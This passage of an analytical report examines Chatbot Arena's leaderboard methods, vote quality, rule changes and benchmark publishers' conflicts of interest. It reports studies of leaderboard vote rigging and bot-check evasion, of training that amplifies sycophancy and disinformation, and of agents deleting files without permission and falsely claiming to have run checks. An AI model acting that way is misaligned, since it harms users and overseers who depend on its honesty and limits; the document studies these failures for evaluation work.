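That is a sensible way to run a website that depends on volunteers who come for good answers. Arena's founders proposed a different rule in their 2024 paper, which was to favour the pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was using that rule. The two rules will often select the same pairs near the top, where strong models are hard to separate, and differ for a middling model with few votes. This is the clearest case in the dispute where Arena cited visitors' enjoyment to justify a decision that also affects the measurement. Arena made that decision before it sold evaluations,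 but it already needed many visitors.

Extra exposure makes a model's score more precise but doesn't by itself raise the expected score. A model with ten times the votes has about a third of the standard error. The team was more worried that exposure gives developers data.

### Who gets the prompts, and are they worth having?

A provider that runs its own model receives the text of every request the model answers, and can keep it. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of battles that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose licences are more permissive, received 8.8%.

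Arena said the 8.8% figure for open models was wrong because the team had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena's own figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about the word "open". The 8.8% is accurate for the narrower of the team's two open categories, and the two categories together make up 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

Neither percentage measures what the developers of open models receive. Outside companies often host those models, and the host then receives the requests. According to the audit, a developer in that position has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its own models' battles. Private testing widens the difference, because each extra variant also receives requests.

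To test whether the data is useful, the team gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of further training, with conversations from Arena making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena had chosen from its users' requests.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
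|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly, so Singh and colleagues concluded that the benefit was specific to Arena.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't carry over to the live site. The team had chosen ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on exactly the kind of prompt the test contains. If the improvement were treated as an Arena result, it would be worth about 200 points, far more than the team claims for anything on the live site. The preprint abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* placed the 112% gain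 "on the arena distribution", but the later NeurIPS abstract is more careful and places it on ArenaHard.

Arena didn't raise another problem. Its conversations are real people's requests, so training on them might simply make a model better at answering real people, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't measure that improvement. To separate a general improvement from overfitting (learning the quirks of one test), the team would have needed a fourth version trained on the same amount of ordinary chat from another source, and a second test with human judges.

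The audit offers some evidence that one month's prompts can help a lab prepare for the next month's. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. That is enough overlap to give a lab with plenty of Arena data an edge, though a fairly small one if it only memorised repeated questions. Singh and colleagues think labs probably use the data to gain an advantage, but they have no direct evidence of any lab doing so. The Decoder quoted Arena's team as writing that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

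### What happens to the ranking when models leave

Arena can't keep every model in battles indefinitely, so its policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. According to the audit, nobody outside Arena could check decisions made under such a rule.

Arena's public code listed 47 retired models. Singh and colleagues counted 205, out of 243, that had appeared in an average of ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and called them "silently deprecated". The paper also says that 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones were either inactive or officially retired. Those shares add up to about 205 models, so the 205 seem to include some on Arena's public list, which were not silently deprecated. Even if all 47 are among them,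 at least 158 models dropped out without an announcement.

Some of the models may have dropped out without anyone deciding to remove them. The site has a limited number of votes each day and gives priority to new models and the top ten. Private variants count as new models, so a lab that tests 27 of them uses up battles that older public models would otherwise have had.

An inactive model keeps its last score, which can become misleading as Arena's prompts change. The Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare models that have never met, and this is reliable only while the testing conditions stay the same. More than 80% of prompts were in English in April 2023, but by January 2025 the share was closer to 50%. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. The leaderboard therefore compares models that left early, and were scored mostly on English prompts, with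 models scored on prompts in many languages.

Retiring one model can also change the order of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles among four models mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. When all four models stayed to the end, B's early wins over D and its later losses to D both counted. Retiring D halfway through prevented those later losses, and B and C ended up ranked too high and A and D too low.

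The other danger is that the ranking splits into groups of models with no battles between them. Suppose A has only been compared with B, and C only with D. Adding 100 points to both A and B wouldn't change the predicted result of either matchup, so the votes can't determine whether A is better than C. In a second simulation, which had seven models and too few links between them, several came out in the wrong order. The paper doesn't show that this has happened on the real site. It is less likely there because new models are compared with current ones, which have usually been compared with older ones, so a chain of comparisons connects most of the list. The shift in what people ask is the more realistic problem, because the audit measured it in Arena's own data, although it didn't measure how many real rankings changed as a result.

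Arena accepted part of this criticism and promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to label the retired ones. The labels would tell readers which scores are old, but Arena could update those scores only by putting some retired models back into battles from time to time, which would give visitors weaker answers.

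## What do unpaid users' votes reward?

Private testing lets a lab find the variant that Arena's voters like best, so the value of the ranking depends on what those voters like. Unpaid visitors have no particular reason to check answers, and nobody compares their votes with a correct answer. A vote therefore records which answer one person preferred on one occasion, but it doesn't show that either answer was right, because people can prefer one wrong answer to another.

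A user's vote is close to the ideal measurement for a poem or a difficult letter, because the person who made the request knows best what it was for. Factual questions are harder to judge, since a user who doesn't know the answer may have little to go on except how the two replies look.

### Long answers and cheerful answers

Length has the largest measured effect on Arena's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much length and three kinds of formatting help an answer. The last two columns below convert those estimates into win rates and Arena points, on the assumption that LMSYS measured each feature in standard deviations, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers.

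| Feature, one unit more than the opponent | Coefficient | Win rate between equal models | Worth in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

A model that habitually writes longer answers than its competitors could therefore gain several times the 12 points that may separate first place from second. Formatting looks more important if the calculation leaves out length (the figure for lists rises to 0.111), probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

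Tone has a smaller effect on votes than length does. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a Google model to label the tone of each reply. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this may partly reflect cheerful models being better or wordier. After LMArena controlled for model and answer length, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285, compared with 0.2381 for length. Emojis had almost no effect. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and LMArena attributed this to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them.

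Neither of these analyses has a term for confidence or flattery, which are different from enthusiasm. The evidence on flattery comes from outside Arena. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic models again. In experiments about personal conflicts, they also thought these models were less biased. Arena's visitors probably respond to flattery too, but these experiments don't show how many Arena points it is worth.

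### How style control works

Arena's remedy, called style control, adds the features in the table to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The ordinary version explains each result only by the strengths of the two models. Style control also records how the two answers differed:

ln(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + (length coefficient × length difference) + (list coefficient × list difference) + …

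LMSYS measures the length difference as a proportion, before putting it on a common scale with the other features:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Arena divides the difference in length by the combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 words differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33. It then estimates all the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. It can separate the two because the same model gives a longer answer than its opponent in some battles and a shorter one in others. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

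The adjustment changed the August 2024 rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. When LMArena later added tone to the adjustment, Grok-3 and the chat-tuned Llama 4 Maverick fell.

Style control can also take away points that a model deserves. LMSYS gave the example of a model explaining its steps on a reasoning question. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate, and a calculation based on past votes can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate them.

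The method has other limits. It uses one length coefficient for every request, although people presumably want more words in an essay than in a reply to "what time is it?". It can't adjust for a feature that nobody has measured. It also doesn't account for factual accuracy, so a false answer keeps any vote it wins over a true one of the same length and layout.

### How good are the votes?

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared their crowd's votes with the judgments of Berkeley graduate students on a sample of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. They didn't tell the students which model had written which answer and asked them to check the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. The crowd agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time when the weaker model was Llama 2 13B and 79% when it was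 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Chiang and colleagues blamed the crowd's lower agreement mostly on voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The crowd still preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2, as the students did, but in 81% of verdicts rather than 87% to 89%. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 250 points instead of 330 to 370. The errors shrank the lead without reversing it, but this was an easy test because the models were far apart.

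Votes cast at random generally have that effect. If a share r of voters choose at random, a model that would otherwise win a share p of its battles wins

(1 − r) × p + r/2

which is closer to half but on the same side of it. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tried this on about 55,000 real Arena votes. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two of their three test models moved five places and the third didn't move. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, and the two that moved were ranked 36th and 39th of 64, where small changes in score can easily reorder the list. Nobody had studied how ordinary visitors behave, so the 10% was an assumption.

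In an undated critique, Surge AI reported that it had examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as big. Surge sells human evaluation and competes with Arena for customers. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it treated ties.

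Those details matter because Surge disagreed with 52% of the votes, while a coin would disagree with Surge only 50% of the time if every vote were a choice between two answers. Either Arena's voters are worse than chance, or the sample contained many ties, close calls or votes picked because they looked wrong. The graduate students disagreed with the crowd 17% to 27% of the time. Surge is right that length helps, but its claim that emojis are one of the easiest ways to climb the ranking doesn't fit LMArena's figures.

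Disagreement doesn't prove carelessness either. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to assess answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, and gave them as much time as they wanted. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students never scored above 0.27 and sometimes scored below zero. An operator that discarded every vote others disagreed with would lose many honest votes.

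The crowd also appears to be consistent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. If visitors had been paying less and less attention, that share should have drifted towards half. Consistent votes aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a steady preference for long answers would look just as stable.

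### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that removing two of 57,477 older votes, or 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, a GPT-4 version had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another GPT-4 version.

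MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges, was much sturdier, and changing its leader took removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Expert judging may explain part of the difference, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have been further apart. A similar ranking of basketball teams changed leaders after the removal of 17 of 109,892 games, and careless voting can't explain that result. When two competitors are almost equal, a few results decide which comes first. Huang and colleagues' finding is a good reason to ignore tiny leads, but it isn't evidence of bad votes.

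Someone might try to change a ranking by adding dishonest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline simulation to estimate that roughly a thousand such votes could change the leading positions on a site without defences. The researchers had warned Arena in August 2024 and worked with it on countermeasures. When they published in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

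### Bets on the leaderboard

Bettors, as well as model providers, can gain from a change at the top of Arena's leaderboard, because Polymarket and Kalshi, two sites where people trade contracts on future events, use it to settle bets. A snapshot from Struct shows 7,380 traders and $5 million in volume on Polymarket's contract for which company has the best model at the end of June 2026. According to DeFi Rate, a trade site, both companies will check the text leaderboard on 31 December 2026 to settle their next contracts.

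These contracts use the version of the table without style control, so they reward whatever advantage a model gets from long answers. Accrue lists a parallel contract on the version with style control, which its rules describe as Arena's default. Polymarket breaks ties with unrounded scores, so a fraction of a point too small to matter to someone choosing a chatbot could decide who gets paid.

The bets give people with no AI model of their own a reason to interfere by a set date. They also make a temporary change valuable, even if Arena corrects it the next day. However, a large trading volume doesn't mean that one person could win a large sum, and a motive is not evidence that anyone has interfered.

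### What the defences catch

By late 2024 Arena was using bot checks, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a filter for the most repeated prompts, and it was adding a login. Zhao and colleagues thought these measures were better at stopping bots than at telling careful voters from careless ones. The bot checks weren't reliable either. In October 2024 the team got 100 automated requests past them and cast a vote, choosing only ties to avoid affecting the ranking.

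Arena also looks for visitors whose votes differ from earlier visitors' votes on the same pairs. Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of this detector on 25 plainly abnormal users, such as people who typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary ones. On a cautious setting, it caught 13 of the abnormal users (52%) and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. On a more aggressive setting, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. The 90% true positive rate reported in the paper is the share of users flagged on the cautious setting who were abnormal, not the share of abnormal users caught.

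A determined manipulator would be harder to spot than someone typing "hi". In the 2025 simulation, detection worked against crude manipulation but failed when the dishonest voter otherwise behaved like everyone else. Publishing slightly blurred scores helped but made the table less accurate. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) likewise found that filtering votes reduced the effect of organised voting without removing it. These defences mainly make manipulation harder, which may be enough when there is little to gain.

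### Training models to win an audience

Voters' tastes can affect the models themselves as well as the ranking. Many labs train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab trains the chatbot to score well on those predictions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. That can happen if the people choosing tend to reward agreement. Arena's votes are the same kind of data, and its paying customers can use their test results to improve a model.

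El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model is trained to win over an audience. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write pairs of social media posts, sales pitches and campaign statements that stayed faithful to the source material. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people and voted for the version it preferred. El and Zou then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the winning versions.

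The largest change was in social media posts. The trained version beat the original 57.5% of the time, which would be a lead of about 50 points on Arena's scale. Disinformation rose by 188.6% from a low base. The share of posts containing it went from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more in every hundred, according to *Agents Go Shopping, Intelligence Redefined, Better Text in Pictures*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch. El and Zou also reported that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation.

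The experiment's weak point was its audience. GPT-4o mini played all 20 members as film characters, and another AI model judged which posts were misleading. Real visitors to Arena may punish falsehoods more often, particularly on subjects they know. El and Zou's result shows that training for approval can make a model less truthful even when it is told to be accurate, but not how much this has happened to models trained on Arena's data.

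### Why not just use tests with right answers?

A fixed test with an answer key avoids many of these problems, but it misses much of what people use chatbots for. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's early prompts into 600 topics, and the largest, wordplay, made up only 1% of the total. A single exam score would also hide how much the gap between two models varies by topic. On small samples of prompts with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time at programming games in Python but only 53% of the time at recommending films.

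LMArena argues that human preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex" and that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. That is a fair defence of asking the public. Even Zhao and colleagues, who were critical of the site, thought that split votes on open-ended questions are useful because they can show that two models are about equally good. But Arena's voters aren't a random sample of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and noted that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

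### What careful voting would cost

Arena's founders asked visitors only to pick the better answer because they wanted to "reduce friction" and collect more data. Few people would spend four minutes checking facts for each vote, as the graduate students did, in exchange for free access to a chatbot. At that rate, the 240,000 votes Arena had by January 2024 would have taken 16,000 hours.

But a ranking doesn't need as many votes if the voters are careful. Random votes add noise and shrink the gaps between models, so for closely matched models N votes are worth only about

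N × (1 − r)²

careful ones, where r is again the share cast at random. If 30% of votes were random, 100,000 votes would be worth about 49,000 careful ones. Arena could then add a step that removed all the random votes, lose half its total and still have an equally precise ranking. But an operator that charges by volume would have half as much to sell, so keeping voting quick and pleasant is good for its income even when a slower process would measure just as well.

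More votes don't reduce a bias that visitors share, such as a preference for long answers. Only checking, or a correction such as style control, can do that.

Zhao and colleagues asked in 2024 how a platform could add quality controls without putting visitors off, and left the question open. None of these studies measured how many votes a platform would lose by adding a checking step, or how much accuracy it would gain. The closest figure comes from the small test of Arena's detector, where catching eight more abnormal users meant wrongly flagging seven more ordinary ones. Arena could measure the trade-off directly by asking a random share of visitors to give a reason for each vote, then checking whether they vote less often than other visitors and whether experts agree with them more often.

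## Has Arena changed since it began selling evaluations?

The audit's data ended before Arena opened its paid service in September 2025, so any evidence about the sales has to come from what Arena did afterwards.

Arena had reasons to please the labs before it began selling evaluations. LMSYS wrote in its 2024 rules that the site's only funding was gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits (free use of commercial models), with "no strings attached". But the site couldn't afford to pay for every answer, so it had reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supplied them. Unreleased models also drew visitors, and the student project gained prestige when the largest labs quoted its ranking. By spring 2025 the founders were about to raise $100 million, and heavy traffic and famous participants would have helped them do so.

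These motives encourage the same behavior as paid testing. If a practice began before September 2025 and continued afterwards, that isn't evidence that the sales caused it. Improvements are just as hard to attribute, because Arena was responding to the audit's criticism while it was becoming a business.

### How the rules changed

LMSYS published the first rules in March 2024 and revised them that May. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains the rules from mid-2025, just after the audit, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* contains those of 30 April 2026.

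| Subject | May 2024 | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Allowed, with no mention of how many | Several allowed, if capacity permits | Several allowed, if capacity permits |
| Withdrawing an unreleased model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Score of a model tested before release | No label | No label | "Preliminary" until it has enough new votes |
| Retired models | No public list | Public list from 15 June 2025 | Public list |
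| Battles between public models only | No minimum | No minimum | At least 20% |
| Data released to the public | 20% of votes, with prompts and answers | All votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, and possibly some conversations | "A fraction of the data" |
| Data given to a lab after a private test | Up to 20% of votes, which the public would also get later | Up to 20% of votes, with no promise to the public | Conversation data, with no stated limit |

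Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates the "preliminary" label to 18 September 2025. The label covers more models than Arena originally proposed, because it applies to any model that a lab tested anonymously and then released. But Arena doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, and it doesn't promise to discard the votes from the private test.

Arena has also lowered the minimum number of votes for listing a model from 2,000 to 1,000, though it says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of ten identical copies of a model would be overrated by about 17 points on average. Discarding the test votes would remove this bias, while a label only warns readers about it. Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1.

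The rules now address the problem of Llama 4 Maverick, the ranked model that nobody could download. A lab may list a model shortly before its release if it confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ or if the release doesn't follow within two weeks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, also limits the leaderboard to models available worldwide and drops an earlier provision that let a lab choose the standing instructions for its public model.

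Arena's written promises about data have weakened. In 2024, it promised to give labs only data that the public would also receive later. That promise was gone by mid-2025, and the 20% limit was gone by April 2026. Arena may still be releasing as much data as before, but it is no longer committed to doing so.

There is now better evidence that training on Arena's data can raise a model's rank on Arena. The audit had tested this only on ArenaHard, not on the live site. Arena has since trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its own votes along with scores from a written rubric. The model rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, which is based on votes from real users. The rubric may account for part of the gain, and the result may not apply to text models.

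The 2024 rules included a question about funding and conflicts of interest. LMArena had removed it by mid-2025, before it began selling evaluations. Neither 2026 version of the rules mentions the paid service or explains how Arena separates the people who sell evaluations from those who run the ranking.

### Which of the audit's recommendations did Arena adopt?

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted one of them.

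| Recommendation | Outcome | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Refused | Only the lab sees the scores of unreleased variants, and it can withdraw them |
| Set a public limit on private variants per lab | Refused | No limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models even-handedly | Not adopted | The grounds for retirement don't distinguish between them, but nothing requires an even result |
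| Choose pairs of models fairly, where votes are most informative | Partly adopted | Public models are usually equally likely to appear, with exceptions |
| Disclose which models have been retired | Adopted | A public list since June 2025 |

LMArena wrote in 2025 that it publishes scores only for available models so that people can "verify results through their own testing". That is a fair reason to leave unreleased variants off the main table, but it doesn't explain why Arena couldn't publish the number of variants each lab tested. Readers could use that number to estimate how much of the winning score is due to luck.

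Arena's rules allow exceptions to equal exposure for "leaderboard integrity" and users' experience. In April 2026 Arena gave new and leading models as examples, but the later version of the rules omits them. Arena argues that its weighting of battles keeps uneven exposure from biasing the scores. The weighting does prevent this bias, but it widens the margins of error and can't correct for a lab's choice of its luckiest variant.

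### What the 20% rule permits

Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Up to 80% of battles can therefore include one unreleased model, so up to 40% of the answers visitors read can come from unreleased models.

That is the maximum, and the rules don't give the actual share. Even at the maximum, the votes would still contribute to the public ranking, since unreleased models can serve as shared opponents. But private variants can leave after about 1,000 votes, so they are less useful for this than models that stay for months.

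The rule reserves some votes for the public ranking, which earlier versions didn't do. It also leaves Arena a lot of room to sell private tests.

### More votes, and more filters

The dated changes to Arena's vote filtering made it stricter, whereas one would expect looser filters if income from activity had made Arena careless. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. On 17 September 2025, in the same month that the paid service opened, it began discarding votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently. Arena gave no figures for how many votes the later two changes removed.

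Arena has also looked for new sources of votes. Many visitors use the site to chat with one model of their choice. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two random models, and in May it started counting the votes. This brought in many more votes a day and narrowed the margins of error, but it also introduced biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the voter had been chatting with.

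Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry calculation, much as it does for length, and announced both the problem and the fix. An operator interested only in volume would have had no reason to look for the biases. The episode still shows the risk, because the extra votes were less reliable than the old ones and needed correcting.

### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena has responded to the complaint that voters reward false answers. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced a ranking that combines preferences with factual accuracy. It labelled more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles and gave accuracy a default weight of 25%. Arena expects this to keep inaccurate models out of first place. However, Arena chose the weight, and a different one could change the order.

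Agent Mode, which opened in June 2026, doesn't depend on votes between two answers. A visitor gives a whole job, such as building a website, to an agent, which is a model that can use tools and work through many steps. Arena assigns the model at random, so that strong models don't end up with the harder jobs. It then calculates

net improvement = average result with this model − average result if every model were equally likely

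Arena did this for five signals and averaged them. Two measure whether users mark the job a success and whether they praise the work more than they complain. Another measures how well the agent responds to corrections. The other two measure recovery from failed computer commands and attempts to use tools that don't exist, so they depend much less on users' tastes. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, all from people using the site.

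The difficulty is deciding what counts as a good result. Arena originally scored corrections by how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, although each left one mistake unfixed. In September 2026 Arena changed the formula to reward models that need fewer corrections. In October it changed the score for failed commands and began using an AI judge to identify them. Many models moved in the rankings as a result.

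Arena explained both changes, and both make sense, but they show how much depends on the operator's definitions. Esposito and Zhang expected definitions to be an easier way to exert influence than altering a score. Arena says the newest frontier models gained from the change to corrections because they need fewer of them. Needing fewer corrections is a good reason to reward a model, but outsiders could check Arena's explanation more easily if it published the old and new scores side by side. It has promised to release recalculated past scores.

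For its Alignment Index of October 2026, Arena used 90,000 sessions of the same kind to compare 27 models on three types of misbehaviour: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

Users won't reliably report such failures, because someone who believes a false claim has no reason to complain. A person or another AI model has to compare the agent's claims with the record of what it did, and the index is only as accurate as that comparison. Arena mentions no outside check of the index in its short announcements. Independent reviewers could provide a useful one by judging a random sample of sessions without knowing Arena's verdicts or which model was used.

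Arena's latest ranking tests whether agents carry out dangerous requests. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Arena took 735 such requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment. Other AI models graded the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

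Arena hasn't yet tested closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way, but it plans to. It may have started with open models because anyone can run them without the maker's help. When it tests the closed ones, it will have to publish results that could embarrass the biggest labs. It has already published some unflattering findings about them in the Alignment Index.

### Do paying customers rank higher than they should?

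A simple comparison of customers with everyone else would be misleading. The Next Web names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the labs that routinely cite Arena rankings, and labs of that size would rank high with or without a contract. A fair test has to ask whether their models score higher on Arena than outside measurements predict, and whether that gap grew after they started paying:

effect of paying = (customers' gap after − customers' gap before) − (other labs' change over the same period)

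If customers' gap rose from 5 points to 20 while other labs' rose from 0 to 5, the effect would be 10 points. The test needs a list of customers, the date each started paying and the number of private variants each tested. Arena's rules and changelogs contain none of these. The test also needs outside measurements of the same models, preferably blind comparisons by people who resemble Arena's visitors.

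Without a lot of data, only a large effect would be detectable. Suppose the outside measurements predict a model's Arena score with a typical error of 30 points, and there are 50 models in each of the four groups. The margin of error would then be about 17 points either way, too wide to detect the 10-point effect in the example. It would be wider still if the prediction errors for models from the same lab tend to go in the same direction.

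A positive result wouldn't prove favouritism either. Customers buy feedback on what voters like, so their models could score higher on Arena even if Arena treats everyone equally. To distinguish favouritism from the effect of this feedback, an auditor would need Arena's internal records of which votes it discarded and how often it showed each model.

### Would users leave if they lost trust?

*The Trust Paradox* offers a little evidence on how users respond to a ranking they distrust. All eight computer scientists interviewed were sceptical of leaderboards, but the paper concludes that they all still used them as a rough way to narrow the choice of models. One called a ranking a "prior" for limiting the search.

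Some of the paper's own figures don't fully support that conclusion. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one as a filter. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. The participants were students and postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one Canadian university and their contacts, and one researcher did all the interviews and coding.

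Still, the interviews give Arena some reason for confidence. All eight interviewees preferred human-vote rankings to fixed tests, partly because the questions come from real users, though five mentioned that votes could be manipulated. Four wanted to know who the voters are. Seven wanted to see what models cost, and Arena added the cost of each task to its agent rankings in August 2026. Only one brought up conflicts of interest in how leaderboards are run.

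## What happens when benchmark publishers sell to the companies they rank?

Commercial benchmark publishers don't rely on voters, so they avoid most of Arena's problems with long answers and careless votes. But a publisher that chooses the questions and runs the tests itself has more ways to influence a result. Some of the best-known publishers also sell services to the AI labs they rank, which Dave and colleagues list as one way an evaluator can acquire a conflict of interest.

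### What Artificial Analysis sells

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project of its two founders. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, is free to read and combines nine tests into one number for each model. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, the founders said they sell data and reports to large companies choosing AI products, and private benchmarking to AI companies that want their own products tested. They insisted that "no one pays to be on the website".

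A lab can pay Artificial Analysis, which ranks its models, for help in promoting them. On its page for business customers, the company invites model labs to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support". Launch support includes performance figures, "brand assets, and independent validation", according to a brochure from Artificial Analysis (2025). The company also sells subscriptions, which cost a small organisation $417 a month per person, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Larger organisations negotiate a price.

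The brochure doesn't list the labs that buy launch support, and citing the company publicly doesn't show that a lab is a customer, because any lab can quote a free chart. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a recorded conference talk, one of the founders said Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all recently cited the company when they launched models.

Artificial Analysis's customer FAQ says providers can't pay for results, changes of method or a listing. It doesn't explain who chooses the tests, or whether those people also deal with the labs that buy private benchmarking. The founders described a safeguard against cheating by labs, which they call a mystery shopper policy. A lab that gives the company private access to a model could supply a better version than the public gets, so the company opens accounts that don't carry its name and runs the tests again. The founders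 said no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat either.

That safeguard deals with a real problem. The founders recalled that Google used 32 worked examples per topic to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra a higher score than GPT-4. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. A publisher that tests every model the same way can prevent much of this, but anonymous accounts can't protect readers from a publisher that favours a customer.

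Artificial Analysis names its investors, who include Andrew Ng, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Shawn Wang. Wang, known as swyx, conducted the podcast interview in which the founders described their independence, so their interviewer had a stake in the company. Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, disclosed his investment when it covered the index in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

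### Publishers that also sell training data

Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards and sells human-labelled data that labs use to train models. It also helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In June 2025 Meta, whose models Scale ranks, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

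Reuters reported within days of the deal that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. This is some evidence that customers leave over a conflict of interest, as the defence based on reputation predicts. But the reported worry was that Meta might learn about its competitors' research, not that Scale might score Meta's models too generously. Meta's stake in Scale is a documented conflict of interest, but evidence of biased scores would require comparing Meta's results on SEAL with outside measurements before and after the deal.

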